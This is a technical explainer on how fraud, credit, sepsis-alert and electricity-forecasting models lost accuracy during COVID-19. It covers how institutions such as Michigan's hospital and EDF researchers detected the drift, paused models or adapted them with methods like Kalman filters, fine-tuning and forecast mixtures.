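In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) provide a rare direct measurement of how a fraud model trained on pre-pandemic payments performed on later ones. They used online card payments from a major French bank, with one set from 2018 and 2019 and another from 2020 and 2021, and studied two countries separately. They trained LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on three quarters of the earlier payments, then tested it on the remaining quarter and on the later set.

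| LightGBM's score | Earlier payments | Later payments |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, AUROC | 90.0% | 66.5% |
| Country A, AUPR | 18.7% | 0.3% |
| Country B, AUROC | 93.5% | 75.5% |
| Country B, AUPR | 34.8% | 2.7% |

The very large fall in AUPR (the measure that reflects false alarms when fraud is rare) probably means that the model had become much worse at picking out fraud. A lower fraud rate could also have caused the fall, and the bank keeps its fraud rate confidential. But a method that is close to guessing has an AUPR close to the fraud rate, and one such method in country A scored 0.17% in both periods, so the fraud rate probably changed little.

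The study also covered anomaly detectors, which learn only from honest payments and flag whatever looks different. In theory these should stay accurate for longer when only criminals change their behavior, but in 2020 honest customers changed theirs too. A detector that compares each payment with the most similar ones in its training data fell from an AUROC of 68.9% to 55.6% in country A. Another, ECOD, stayed at about 62%, but that was too low for its stability to be worth much.

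The whole decline shouldn't be attributed to COVID-19, because criminals adapt every year and the researchers didn't test the periods just before and just after March 2020 separately. They also didn't retrain the model, as a bank probably would have at some point in those years, so their result is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what customers experienced in April 2020. They recommend retraining LightGBM when there is evidence of shift, which requires recent labels.

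### The Bank of England's survey

The most often cited figure for banks comes from a Bank of England survey in August 2020, which received 32 replies. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports on the 17 British banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK that replied, which together held about 88% of all UK bank assets. It leaves out the other six replies, which came from insurers, because they were too few to represent their industry.

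Around 35% of the banks said that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models. Bholat, Thew and Gharbawi (2021) later added in *How Has the Covid-19 Crisis Impacted the Use of Machine Learning* that 8% reported a benefit. That works out at about nine banks reporting harm, two reporting a benefit and fifteen reporting neither.

The survey asked about machine-learning models in general, so it doesn't give a figure for fraud models. Bholat and colleagues thought large movements in unemployment and mortgage payment relief had probably caused the harm, which fits credit models better than fraud models. They also cautioned that the answers distinguish only between small and large effects and don't show what those effects cost. A bank with one slightly worse model could have given the same answer as a bank with ten failing models.

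A bank that reported no harm to its credit models may also have reported too early to detect any, since few loans granted since March could have fallen 90 days behind by August. None of the banks thought machine learning had become less important, and half thought it had become more important. A follow-up, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off tests.

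### Lost income without default

A credit score ranks borrowers by risk, while a loss model estimates how many borrowers will default in a given economic scenario. Banks use loss models to decide how much money to set aside. According to GARP, a professional association for risk managers, many loss models for mortgages and credit cards relied on the unemployment rate because unemployment and loan losses had historically moved together.

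Suppose that 1% of borrowers who keep their jobs normally default, along with 20% of those who lose them. If 10% of borrowers lose their jobs, the model predicts a default rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If the government replaces much of their lost income and only 3% of those who lost their jobs default, the actual rate is 1.2%, less than half the prediction. This is concept drift, because the relationship between job loss and default has changed.

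*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (Tan, 2026) reports that default rates on American mortgages granted in 2020 and 2021 stayed flat even though unemployment reached 14.8%. In the previous crisis, lenders had instead underestimated defaults. *Credit Scores* cites evidence that mortgage delinquencies rose markedly in 2007–2009 among borrowers with high scores, whom the models had rated as safe.

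Payment holidays also changed the outcome data. Normally, a lender notices trouble when a borrower misses a payment, long before the loan counts as a default. During a payment holiday, the borrower pays nothing but isn't recorded as late. EY's *How COVID-19 is changing credit risk models* warned that these schemes were masking the number of days past due. Deloitte quoted the European Banking Authority's guidance that broad payment holidays "do not have to be automatically classified as forbearance measures", which are concessions to borrowers in difficulty. *Payment holidays in the age of Covid*, from the Bank for International Settlements, stressed that borrowers would still have to make the deferred payments later.

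Lenders also could not treat everyone on a payment holiday as likely to default. By mid-April 2020 nearly a quarter of the mortgages at some specialist British lenders were on payment holidays, according to GlobalCapital's *Could mortgage holidays return after Covid crisis ends?*. By November the share was between 1% and 6%, depending on the lender. British borrowers could ask for a payment holiday without giving a reason, so the group included worried people who could still pay. The Netherlands required proof that COVID-19 had reduced the borrower's income, so a payment holiday there was a better sign of financial difficulty.

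Retraining on these records could make a model's predictions worse. In the invented example, a model refitted to 2020 data would estimate that only 3% of people who lose their jobs default. If the support then ended while 10% of borrowers were still out of work, the refitted model would predict a default rate of 1.2%, and the old model would correctly predict 2.9%. A lender that expected the support to be temporary had good reason to keep the old relationship between job loss and default and adjust the forecast separately.

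Pandemic support didn't protect every borrower. *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans* (2022) followed 58,118 American car loans issued in 2017. Around spring 2020, the monthly default rate jumped among borrowers with weak credit records but barely moved among those with good ones. A model that predicted more defaults would have been partly right about the weaker group, and an average across all borrowers would have hidden that.

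Some of the old relationships held. Telg, Dubinova and Lucas (2023), in *Covid-19, credit risk management modeling, and government support*, found that economic growth remained a stable predictor of credit risk through the pandemic, even though growth swung widely. A model's reliability may depend on which economic measure it uses. Tan tried to improve mortgage models by letting economic conditions alter how they weigh a borrower's payment history. On loans from the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the improvement for 2020–2021 was only a quarter to a third of that in the earlier crisis, when defaults did rise.

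### Which models to check first

Banks published little about the order in which they checked their models, and the Bank of England's questionnaire didn't cover this. At the clothing company Hanesbrands, managers could start with the forecasts that had the largest errors, because sales figures arrived quickly. A bank can't rank its credit models that way when it may have to wait up to two years to see their errors.

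A bank can instead estimate how much damage a model could do before anyone notices, by multiplying the extra wrong decisions per month by the cost of each one and the number of months until the evidence arrives. Suppose the fraud model in the earlier example handles a million payments a day and raises 4,995 extra false alarms a day, each costing £2 to resolve. Those alarms would cost about £300,000 a month, but the jump in alerts is obvious, and a bank that fixes the problem within a week would lose about £70,000.

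Suppose a lender grants 1,000 loans a month of £10,000 each, and the default rate on new loans rises from 2% to 3% without its knowledge. If it loses half the value of each bad loan, the ten extra defaults cost £50,000 a month. That is a sixth of the fraud model's monthly cost, but if the lender takes two years to notice, the total is £1.2 million. It would normally notice sooner, from the first missed payments, but payment holidays hid many of those in 2020, which was a reason to move credit models up the list.

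The same calculation can rank a model last. Britain's Bounce Back Loans, for small businesses, carried a full government guarantee, and lenders approved them without assessing whether the borrower could repay, so a credit model's errors couldn't affect approvals. Bholat and colleagues count more than 1.6 million applications between March and October 2020. Fraud checks mattered more. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sponsored UK Finance's report, described criminals who turned personal accounts into business ones and then applied for several loans at different banks.

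## Hospital sepsis alerts: deciding whether to switch a model off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts after nurses complained about how many there were. A lender that distrusted its credit model could adjust the forecasts by hand while it waited for evidence, but a hospital had less room to wait because nurses had to respond to a model's alerts on every shift.

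### How the alerts work

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves the odds of survival. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan doctor who studied the alerts, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that sepsis is often unclear while it is developing and can be identified with certainty only afterward. Breathlessness and a fast heart rate also occur in many other illnesses. One user of the alerts told MedCity News (2021) about a patient whose rapidly worsening lung disease set them off. Such warnings appeared two or three times a day, and he thought they distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

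The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018. Epic sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters between 2013 and 2015 at three health systems, and Michigan was not one of them.

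The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input, such as age, a test result or a drug received, by a fixed weight, then adds these up and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Singh described the score as the percentage chance that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours. At Michigan the model produced a new score every 20 minutes, and a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. The hospital's operations committee chose that threshold from the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

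A threshold that low produces many false alarms by design. If the scores were well calibrated, about 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis within six hours. A hospital may accept that because checking a patient takes minutes and missing a case can be fatal.

### Alerts at 24 hospitals

Michigan paused the alerts three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses felt the number of alerts had become untenable, Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

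Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether alerts had risen. They used scores from 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 at 24 hospitals in four health systems based in Ann Arbor, New York, Boston and St Louis. They applied Michigan's threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They then lined up the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case, so "week 3" means three weeks after that case.

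In the eight weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals together produced between 863 and 983 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10%. The table starts three weeks before the first case. Its last column is the calculated share if alerts had stayed at 953 a day.

| Week relative to first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert | Share if alerts had stayed at 953 |
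|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% | 9.4% |
| −2 | 10,001 | 956 | 10% | 9.5% |
| −1 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% | 14.7% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% | 14.6% |

The researchers mainly compared week −3 with week 3. The number of patients fell by 35%, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations to make room, while alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert more than doubled. That share generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. Michigan's pause came while its own alerts were rising.

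### Fewer patients or more alerts

The share rose partly because the hospitals had fewer patients. If alerts had stayed at 953 while the number of patients fell to 6,634, the share would have been 953 / 6,634 = 14.4%. On this calculation, the drop in patients accounts for 5.0 points of the 11.2-percentage-point rise, and the extra alerts account for the other 6.2.

The calculation assumes that the 3,525 patients missing by week 3 would have triggered no alerts. That might be nearly true of fairly healthy people coming in for planned operations, but some of them would surely have triggered one. If they had triggered alerts at the old average rate, their absence should have cut the total to about 622 a day, but the actual total was 1,363. So between 410 and 741 alerts a day need another explanation, if the missing patients were no sicker than average.

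The share had already risen to 11% in week 1, entirely because patient numbers had fallen, and the hospitals were producing slightly fewer alerts than before. The number of alerts started to climb in week 2 and was 58% above the old level by week 5.

Staffing determined which of these increases a nurse noticed. If a hospital kept all its nurses on duty while patient numbers fell, alerts per nurse rose 43%, as total alerts did. If each nurse still looked after the same number of patients, alerts per nurse rose in line with the share of patients who triggered them, so a ward of 30 patients went from about three alerts a day to about six.

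### Two explanations for the extra alerts

Finlayson and colleagues, in their 2021 letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, blamed "spurious alerting" and wrote that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". This would be concept drift, since fevers that once suggested a bacterial infection were now often caused by COVID-19. A model with fixed weights would keep treating the two kinds of fever alike.

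Wong, Cao and colleagues wrote that cancelled operations and sicker patients could explain the higher share. This would be covariate shift. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, and a model that works properly should give such patients higher scores. Singh co-wrote both papers and gave both explanations in the university's account.

A rise in alerts isn't enough to tell whether the model's precision fell. If the extra patients it flagged had COVID-19 and no bacterial infection, its precision fell. But if bacterial sepsis was as common among them as among the patients it used to flag, its precision stayed the same and nurses just had more alerts to check.

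Wong, Cao and colleagues didn't measure accuracy in their letter. The nearest thing to a test is a nine-hospital study cited by Kamran and colleagues, in which the model separated patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This is evidence against a complete breakdown, but the letter's explanation could still be right. Adding ten points to the score of every patient with COVID-19, for example, would not have changed how the model ranked those patients against one another, but it would have moved many of them above patients who had bacterial sepsis and no COVID-19.

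The definition of sepsis makes this harder still. Researchers often identify sepsis from orders for cultures and antibiotics combined with signs of organ failure. A patient with severe COVID-19 but no bacterial infection could meet that definition if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics as a precaution. A study would then count the alert as correct, but the nurse who received it would be following a procedure designed for bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues warned that such procedures might not suit COVID-19 even when the alerts were accurate.

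### A weak model before the pandemic

The model had performed poorly at Michigan before COVID-19. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations there between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), according to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, yet raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, against 7% of patients overall, so staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have had to check eight people to find one case.

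Epic replied that Michigan had set its threshold low, according to Healthcare Innovation. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The definition of sepsis matters more to the dispute. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms, but said the result was a model of sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

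Kamran and colleagues tested that criticism on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from October 2018 to December 2020. They evaluated the model three times, each time excluding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Precision | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
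| Only those before clinicians ordered any test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The last row covers the alerts that could have told staff something new. Their precision, 5%, is about the same as the rate of sepsis among all hospitalisations (4.9%), so a nurse could have done as well by checking patients at random. The researchers think this is partly because the model takes antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model then warns staff about something the doctor has already noticed.

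This may also have added to the alerts in April 2020. If doctors gave more antibiotics to patients with COVID-19, the scores would have risen because of the prescriptions, whether or not more patients had sepsis. The 24-hospital study didn't examine this.

Wong, Otles and colleagues used only data from before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain the weakness they found. Their records already existed in April 2020, but they didn't publish their results until June 2021. A hospital that had tested the model on its own patients before the pandemic would have known that it had little to lose by pausing the alerts.

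### The return of the alerts, and version 2

Finlayson and colleagues wrote that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model, but the alerts came back. In the University of Michigan account of the 24-hospital study, Singh described the threshold of 6 in the present tense. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that Michigan and three other health systems used the first version for live alerts until they replaced it with version 2. Their Michigan data on version 2 start on 11 November 2024, so the old alerts must have returned before then. They don't say when the alerts returned or what evidence supported the return.

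The old version also performed poorly at a health system in Houston, which adopted it in December 2022, a year and a half after the critical validation. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two of the system's emergency departments during 2023. Within six hours of an alert, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases with a precision of 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

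Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 visits at four hospital systems, with version 1 running silently in the background. Across the four systems, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13% to 26% for version 2 and 7% to 14% for version 1.

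Michigan had the lowest figures for version 2, with an AUROC of 0.82 and a precision of 13%, so its staff would still have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. That estimate excludes the 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases in which patients met the definition within their first hour, before a blood count was available. Version 2 has no reliable score for such patients.

A high AUROC can also overstate how well a model works for staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues evaluated version 2 in two ways in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston. Using each patient's highest score, as most studies do, gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Evaluating the scores hour by hour, as nurses see them, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every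 true one. Tufts hadn't tuned the model to its own patients, which probably lowered both results.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tuned the model at Mass General Brigham in Boston, one of the four hospital systems in the 2020 count, and reported the results in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. But at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of those patients had sepsis.

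Version 2 ranks patients much better than version 1, but most of its alerts are false alarms. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using version 2, with a total of 731 hospitals, and more than 100 organisations still using version 1.

### Weighing a pause

A hospital considering pausing its alerts can start with the burden on staff, which it can measure the same day. Suppose each alert takes a nurse ten minutes to check. At Michigan's pre-pandemic precision of 12%, nurses would spend about 80 minutes for each sepsis case found. That might be worthwhile in a normal week, but in the first wave it took time away from patients who were, on average, much sicker. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts are disruptive when staff and equipment are short. A hospital can therefore have good reason to pause alerts without knowing whether the model has become less accurate,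 and Michigan's decision was defensible under either explanation of the extra alerts.

There is little good evidence about what patients lose when a hospital switches off its sepsis alerts. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on the Epic model. They consider the study highly prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are looking harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Wong, Cao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably. The 5% precision that Kamran and colleagues found also suggests that Michigan's patients lost little.

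What replaces the alerts depends on how much staff have come to rely on them. In 85% of sepsis cases at Michigan, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Their own judgement was therefore a workable substitute, although the alerts may have prompted some of those orders. Going back to the older checklists would have helped less, because the best known one counts fever, fast heart rate and fast breathing, which COVID-19 also causes.

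Hospitals can also cut the number of alerts without stopping them. Raising the threshold is quick, but the model then misses more cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a patient for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at Tufts, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. They think patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, which then suppresses a later alert that would have been useful.

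A better compromise may be to keep the model running but hide its scores from staff, as Tufts and Mass General Brigham did when they tested version 2. Nurses then get no alerts, and the hospital still collects the data it needs to judge the model. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have liked to test both versions this way, but couldn't because the hospitals relied on the alerts for clinical care. A hospital in that position has to arrange a replacement, such as regular screening by bedside nurses, before it can turn off the alerts.

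Someone also needs the authority to switch a model off quickly. At Michigan, one committee had set the threshold, and a separate clinical AI committee, headed by Singh, took the model out of use. Epic owned the model, so the committee could stop the alerts but couldn't refit the weights, which a hospital can do with a mortality model it built itself. Wong, Cao and colleagues say health systems are responsible for being able to assess and disable such alerts rapidly. Nurses noticed the problem first, so such a committee also needs a way for them to report problems, which Finlayson and colleagues include in their monitoring checklist.

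The same committee could write down the conditions for restarting the alerts on the day it pauses them. It might require the hidden scores to have a precision of at least 12% on patients admitted since the pause, or a higher figure if 12% was never good enough. Michigan's sepsis patients typically stayed in hospital for about 11 days, so a committee that waited for complete records could have had a first estimate of precision within a few weeks.

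## Electricity demand: adapting a forecast within days

An electricity company can compare its forecast with actual consumption every half hour, whereas Michigan's hospital would have needed weeks to estimate how precise its sepsis alerts were. Researchers could therefore measure how much accuracy electricity forecasts lost in March 2020 and test ways to correct them on the same days.

Grid operators can store very little electricity, so power stations have to match consumption from moment to moment. Companies decide about a day ahead which stations to run. If the forecast is too high, they pay for stations they don't need, and if it is too low, they have to find extra power at short notice.

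### How the French forecast went wrong

EDF, the main French electricity supplier, relies on a generalised additive model. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, built one from public data and followed it through the lockdown. All three worked in EDF's research department. The model adds up separate effects:

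load = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + error

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to past data. For example, a curve for temperature is high on cold days and falls as the weather warms. The inputs are the day of the week, the time of year, whether clocks are on summer time, a long-term trend, the temperature now and over recent days, and consumption one day and one week earlier.

The model has a separate version for each of the 48 half-hours of the day, fitted to consumption from January 2012 to August 2019. Each version gets one new record a day, so after ten days of lockdown it has only ten records of the new conditions.

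From September 2019 to 15 March 2020, the model's MAPE was 1.39%. It rose to 4.83% between 16 March and 15 April, then fell to 3.12% between 16 April and 7 June. The model used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so a company forecasting in real time would probably have had larger errors in all three periods.

The model kept overestimating demand, even though the previous day's load was one of its inputs. In an invented example, a model forecasts 30 plus half of the previous day's load. If the load is normally 60, the forecast is correctly 30 + 30 = 60. If lockdown cuts the load to 50, the forecast drops to 55 the next day and stays there. The lower input removes half the error, but the fixed 30 still reflects electricity use from when people went out to work.

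The model also relied on the normal weekly pattern, in which demand jumps on Monday after a quiet Sunday and drops on Saturday after a busy Friday. Under lockdown, most businesses were closed and people stayed at home all week, so electricity use over the course of a weekday came to resemble a Saturday's. Refitting the model to lockdown data reduced the weight on the previous day's load for Mondays and increased it for Saturdays.

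### Giving recent days more weight

One way to repair the model quickly is to keep all its fitted curves and adjust only how much each one counts. Obst and colleagues gave each effect a multiplier, θ, which left ten numbers to re-estimate for each half-hour. Recency weighting chooses the multipliers that make this sum, over all past days s, as small as possible:

sum of e^(−μ(t − s)) × (actual load on day s − forecast for day s)²

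Here t is the day to be forecast and μ controls how quickly old days lose influence. The last ten days make up about 10% of the total weight if μ is 0.01 and 63% if μ is 0.1. At the larger value, however, the total weight is equivalent to only about ten days of records, which is very little for estimating ten multipliers.

The researchers chose μ by testing values on the last year of their training data, a calm period, which favours slow forgetting. The method cut the error in the first month of lockdown from 4.83% to 3.94%.

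### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter also adjusts the multipliers every day, but it keeps a measure of how uncertain each one is. The size of each adjustment depends on that uncertainty. In the simplest case, with one coefficient and an input equal to 1, the coefficient is the forecast itself, and each day's update is:

gain = P / (P + σ²)

new forecast = old forecast + gain × (truth − old forecast)

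new P = P − P² / (P + σ²) + Q

P is the uncertainty of the coefficient, σ² is the variance of the random noise in the data, and Q is how much the coefficient is allowed to drift from one day to the next.

Suppose the forecast is 60, the true value is 50 and the noise variance is 1. After years of stable data, P might be 0.01. The gain is then 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.0099, and the next forecast is 59.9. The old forecast has the weight of 100 past observations, so one new observation hardly moves it. If the true value stays at 50 and Q is 0, the forecast takes 900 days to come within 1 of 50.

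Now suppose someone resets P to 1 to reflect a change in conditions. The old forecast then counts as a single observation, so the gain becomes 1/2 and the next forecast is 55. P falls to 0.5, so the gain on the following day is 1/3, and if the truth is 50 again the forecast moves to 53.3. After nine days at 50, the forecast is within 1 of the truth. But if the first 50 was a fluke and the truth goes back to 60 the next day, the forecast is wrong by 5 with the reset and by only 0.1 without it.

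A filter can also adapt without a reset if Q is above zero, because P then never shrinks to zero. With Q at 0.01, P settles at about 0.105, and the gap between the forecast and actual demand shrinks by roughly a tenth each day.

Obst and colleagues tried a filter with no drift and one with drift, each with and without a declared break at the start of lockdown. They set the amount of drift using pre-pandemic data. Declaring the break cut the first month's error from 4.81% to 2.79% for the filter without drift, and from 3.66% to 2.73% for the one with drift.

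A reset can't improve the forecast for the first day, however, because the filter needs at least one observation from the new conditions before it can adjust. Someone also has to supply the date of the change. That was easy for an announced lockdown, but a bank may not know when a new kind of fraud against its customers began.

### Fine-tuning, and a week's head start from Italy

Multipliers can make a curve count for more or less, but they can't change its shape. Fine-tuning can, because it adjusts every coefficient in the model. It starts from the old coefficients, β, and repeats a small correction:

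β ← β − α × ∇L(β)

L is the sum of squared errors on the new data, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α is a small step size. The researchers took between 50 and 100 steps each day. A full refit would need far more data than a few weeks of lockdown could provide. Fine-tuning can work with less because coefficients that don't affect predictions for the new data stay the same. For example, data from March don't change the part of the temperature curve that describes hot July afternoons. Almost all the change was in the weights on earlier loads. Fine-tuning reduced the first month's error to 2.78%.

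To improve the very first days, the researchers looked abroad. Italy's national lockdown began on 9 March, about a week before France's, and consumption there had already changed. They fitted a similar model to Italian data from 2015 to 2019, fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onward, and added the resulting change to the French coefficients:

new French β = old French β + ρ × (new Italian β − old Italian β)

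The scale factor ρ is France's total electricity consumption over a year divided by Italy's. This method is transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned in one setting to improve a model in another.

On 16 and 17 March the RMSE was 1,984 megawatts (MW) with the Italian correction, 2,674 MW for the filter with drift and a declared break, and 3,005 MW for the unadapted model. Italian consumption later recovered faster than French consumption, so the correction became inaccurate. Between 16 April and 7 June its error was 6.09%, almost twice that of the unadapted model. Adding fine-tuning on French data reduced the error to 1.72%.

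The method also depends on the virus having hit a similar country earlier. Italy was the first European country hit hard, so its forecasters had no close neighbour to learn from.

### Mixing the forecasts

By this point the researchers had 11 forecasts and no way of knowing which would be best the next day. They combined them in a weighted average:

mixed forecast = p₁ × forecast 1 + p₂ × forecast 2 + …

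The weights p sum to 1, and an algorithm raises the weight of forecasts that would have improved the mixture in the recent past.

They also added a twelfth forecast by running the old additive model as if every day were a Saturday. Earlier forecasts that treated every day of the French lockdown as a non-working day had beaten the grid operator's own. But on its own, the Saturday forecast was worse than the unadapted model, with a MAPE of 6.09% in the first month against 4.83%.

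The Saturday forecast helped the mixture because it was wrong in the opposite direction from the other forecasts. If the true demand is 50 and the other forecasts are 53, 54 and 55, no weighted average of them can be below 53, but an equal mix of 54 and a Saturday forecast of 46 is exactly 50. Including the Saturday forecast reduced the mixture's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. Without it, the mixture had been worse than the best single filter.

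The table gives the MAPE of each method. A dash means that the method didn't apply before lockdown.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, unadapted | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Recency weighting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, no drift | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Kalman filter, no drift, declared break | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
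| Kalman filter with drift | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with drift, declared break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Italian correction | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Italian correction, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81% | 1.72% |
| Every day is Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Mixture without Saturday | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Mixture with Saturday | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

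The lowest error in the first month, 2.54%, was still about twice the mixture's normal error of 1.28%. In the second period the mixture's error was close to normal, at 1.44% without the Saturday forecast and 1.49% with it. The adaptations therefore removed roughly half of the extra error in the first month and most of it after that.

Recency weighting and the drifting filter were also slightly more accurate than the unadapted model before the pandemic. A company already using either one in 2019 would have started lockdown with a smaller error.

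The researchers developed these methods with data that ran to June 2020, so they knew that a break had occurred and roughly what it looked like. A forecaster choosing among the same 12 methods on 17 March would not have known that the Saturday forecast belonged in the mixture or that the Italian correction should be dropped after a few weeks. The mixture partly avoids this problem, because its weights were calculated only from past results and shifted away from both forecasts as the others improved.

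### Frozen and updated networks in Portugal and Melbourne

Neural networks are more flexible, but they had the same problem. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) tested three kinds of network on forecasting Portugal's national consumption a day ahead. On 2019, the best version of each had a mean absolute percentage error of 2.00% for N-BEATS, 2.09% for an LSTM and 2.24% for a TCN. The researchers then retrained these versions with one more year of data and tested them on 2020. Most did worse despite the extra data, especially in spring and summer.

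The networks received each day's actual consumption as an input for the next forecast, but their weights stayed fixed throughout 2020. As with the French model, new inputs weren't enough when the fitted relationships were out of date.

The TCN, which had been the least accurate of the three in 2019, lost the least accuracy. Pelekis and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the old data less closely and so depended less on it. That is plausible, but they compared only three networks, which differ in many other ways. Testing a simpler and a more complex version of the same network on 2020 data would have given better evidence. They recommend the TCN if nobody will monitor the model, and N-BEATS if the company can detect falling accuracy and retrain.

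In *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of continuing to train a network as new data arrive. They used hourly electricity consumption from 13 groups of buildings in and around central Melbourne, which had one of the world's longest lockdowns. They trained each model on the first three months of data, then either froze it or updated it with every new hour. Simple updating can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new data erase what a network learned earlier. The researchers therefore also tested FSNet, one of a family of continual learning methods designed to keep old patterns while adding new ones.

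The table shows the average error in kilowatt-hours for one group of buildings, whose average consumption was 160 kilowatt-hours. The forecasts use only past consumption, except that FSNet also uses the time of day and day of the week.

| Method | Before lockdown | First lockdown | Between lockdowns | Second lockdown | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, frozen | 11.7 | 87.4 | 107.0 | 83.1 | 61.6 |
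| N-BEATS, updated hourly | 7.9 | 15.7 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 13.8 |
| FSNet | 5.8 | 13.6 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Copy the same hour last week | 45.3 | 57.2 | 38.3 | 32.9 | 53.2 |

During lockdown, the frozen network was less accurate than copying last week's figures. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit of updating, because the frozen models' training data for these buildings covered only January to March 2018. By the first lockdown that data was two years old, and it included no Melbourne winter. The French model was trained on more than seven years of data.

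FSNet gave the best forecasts for 12 of the 13 groups of buildings. Its errors were on average 35% lower than those of the next best method. For the remaining group, an ordinary linear model that hadn't been updated since its first three months did better.

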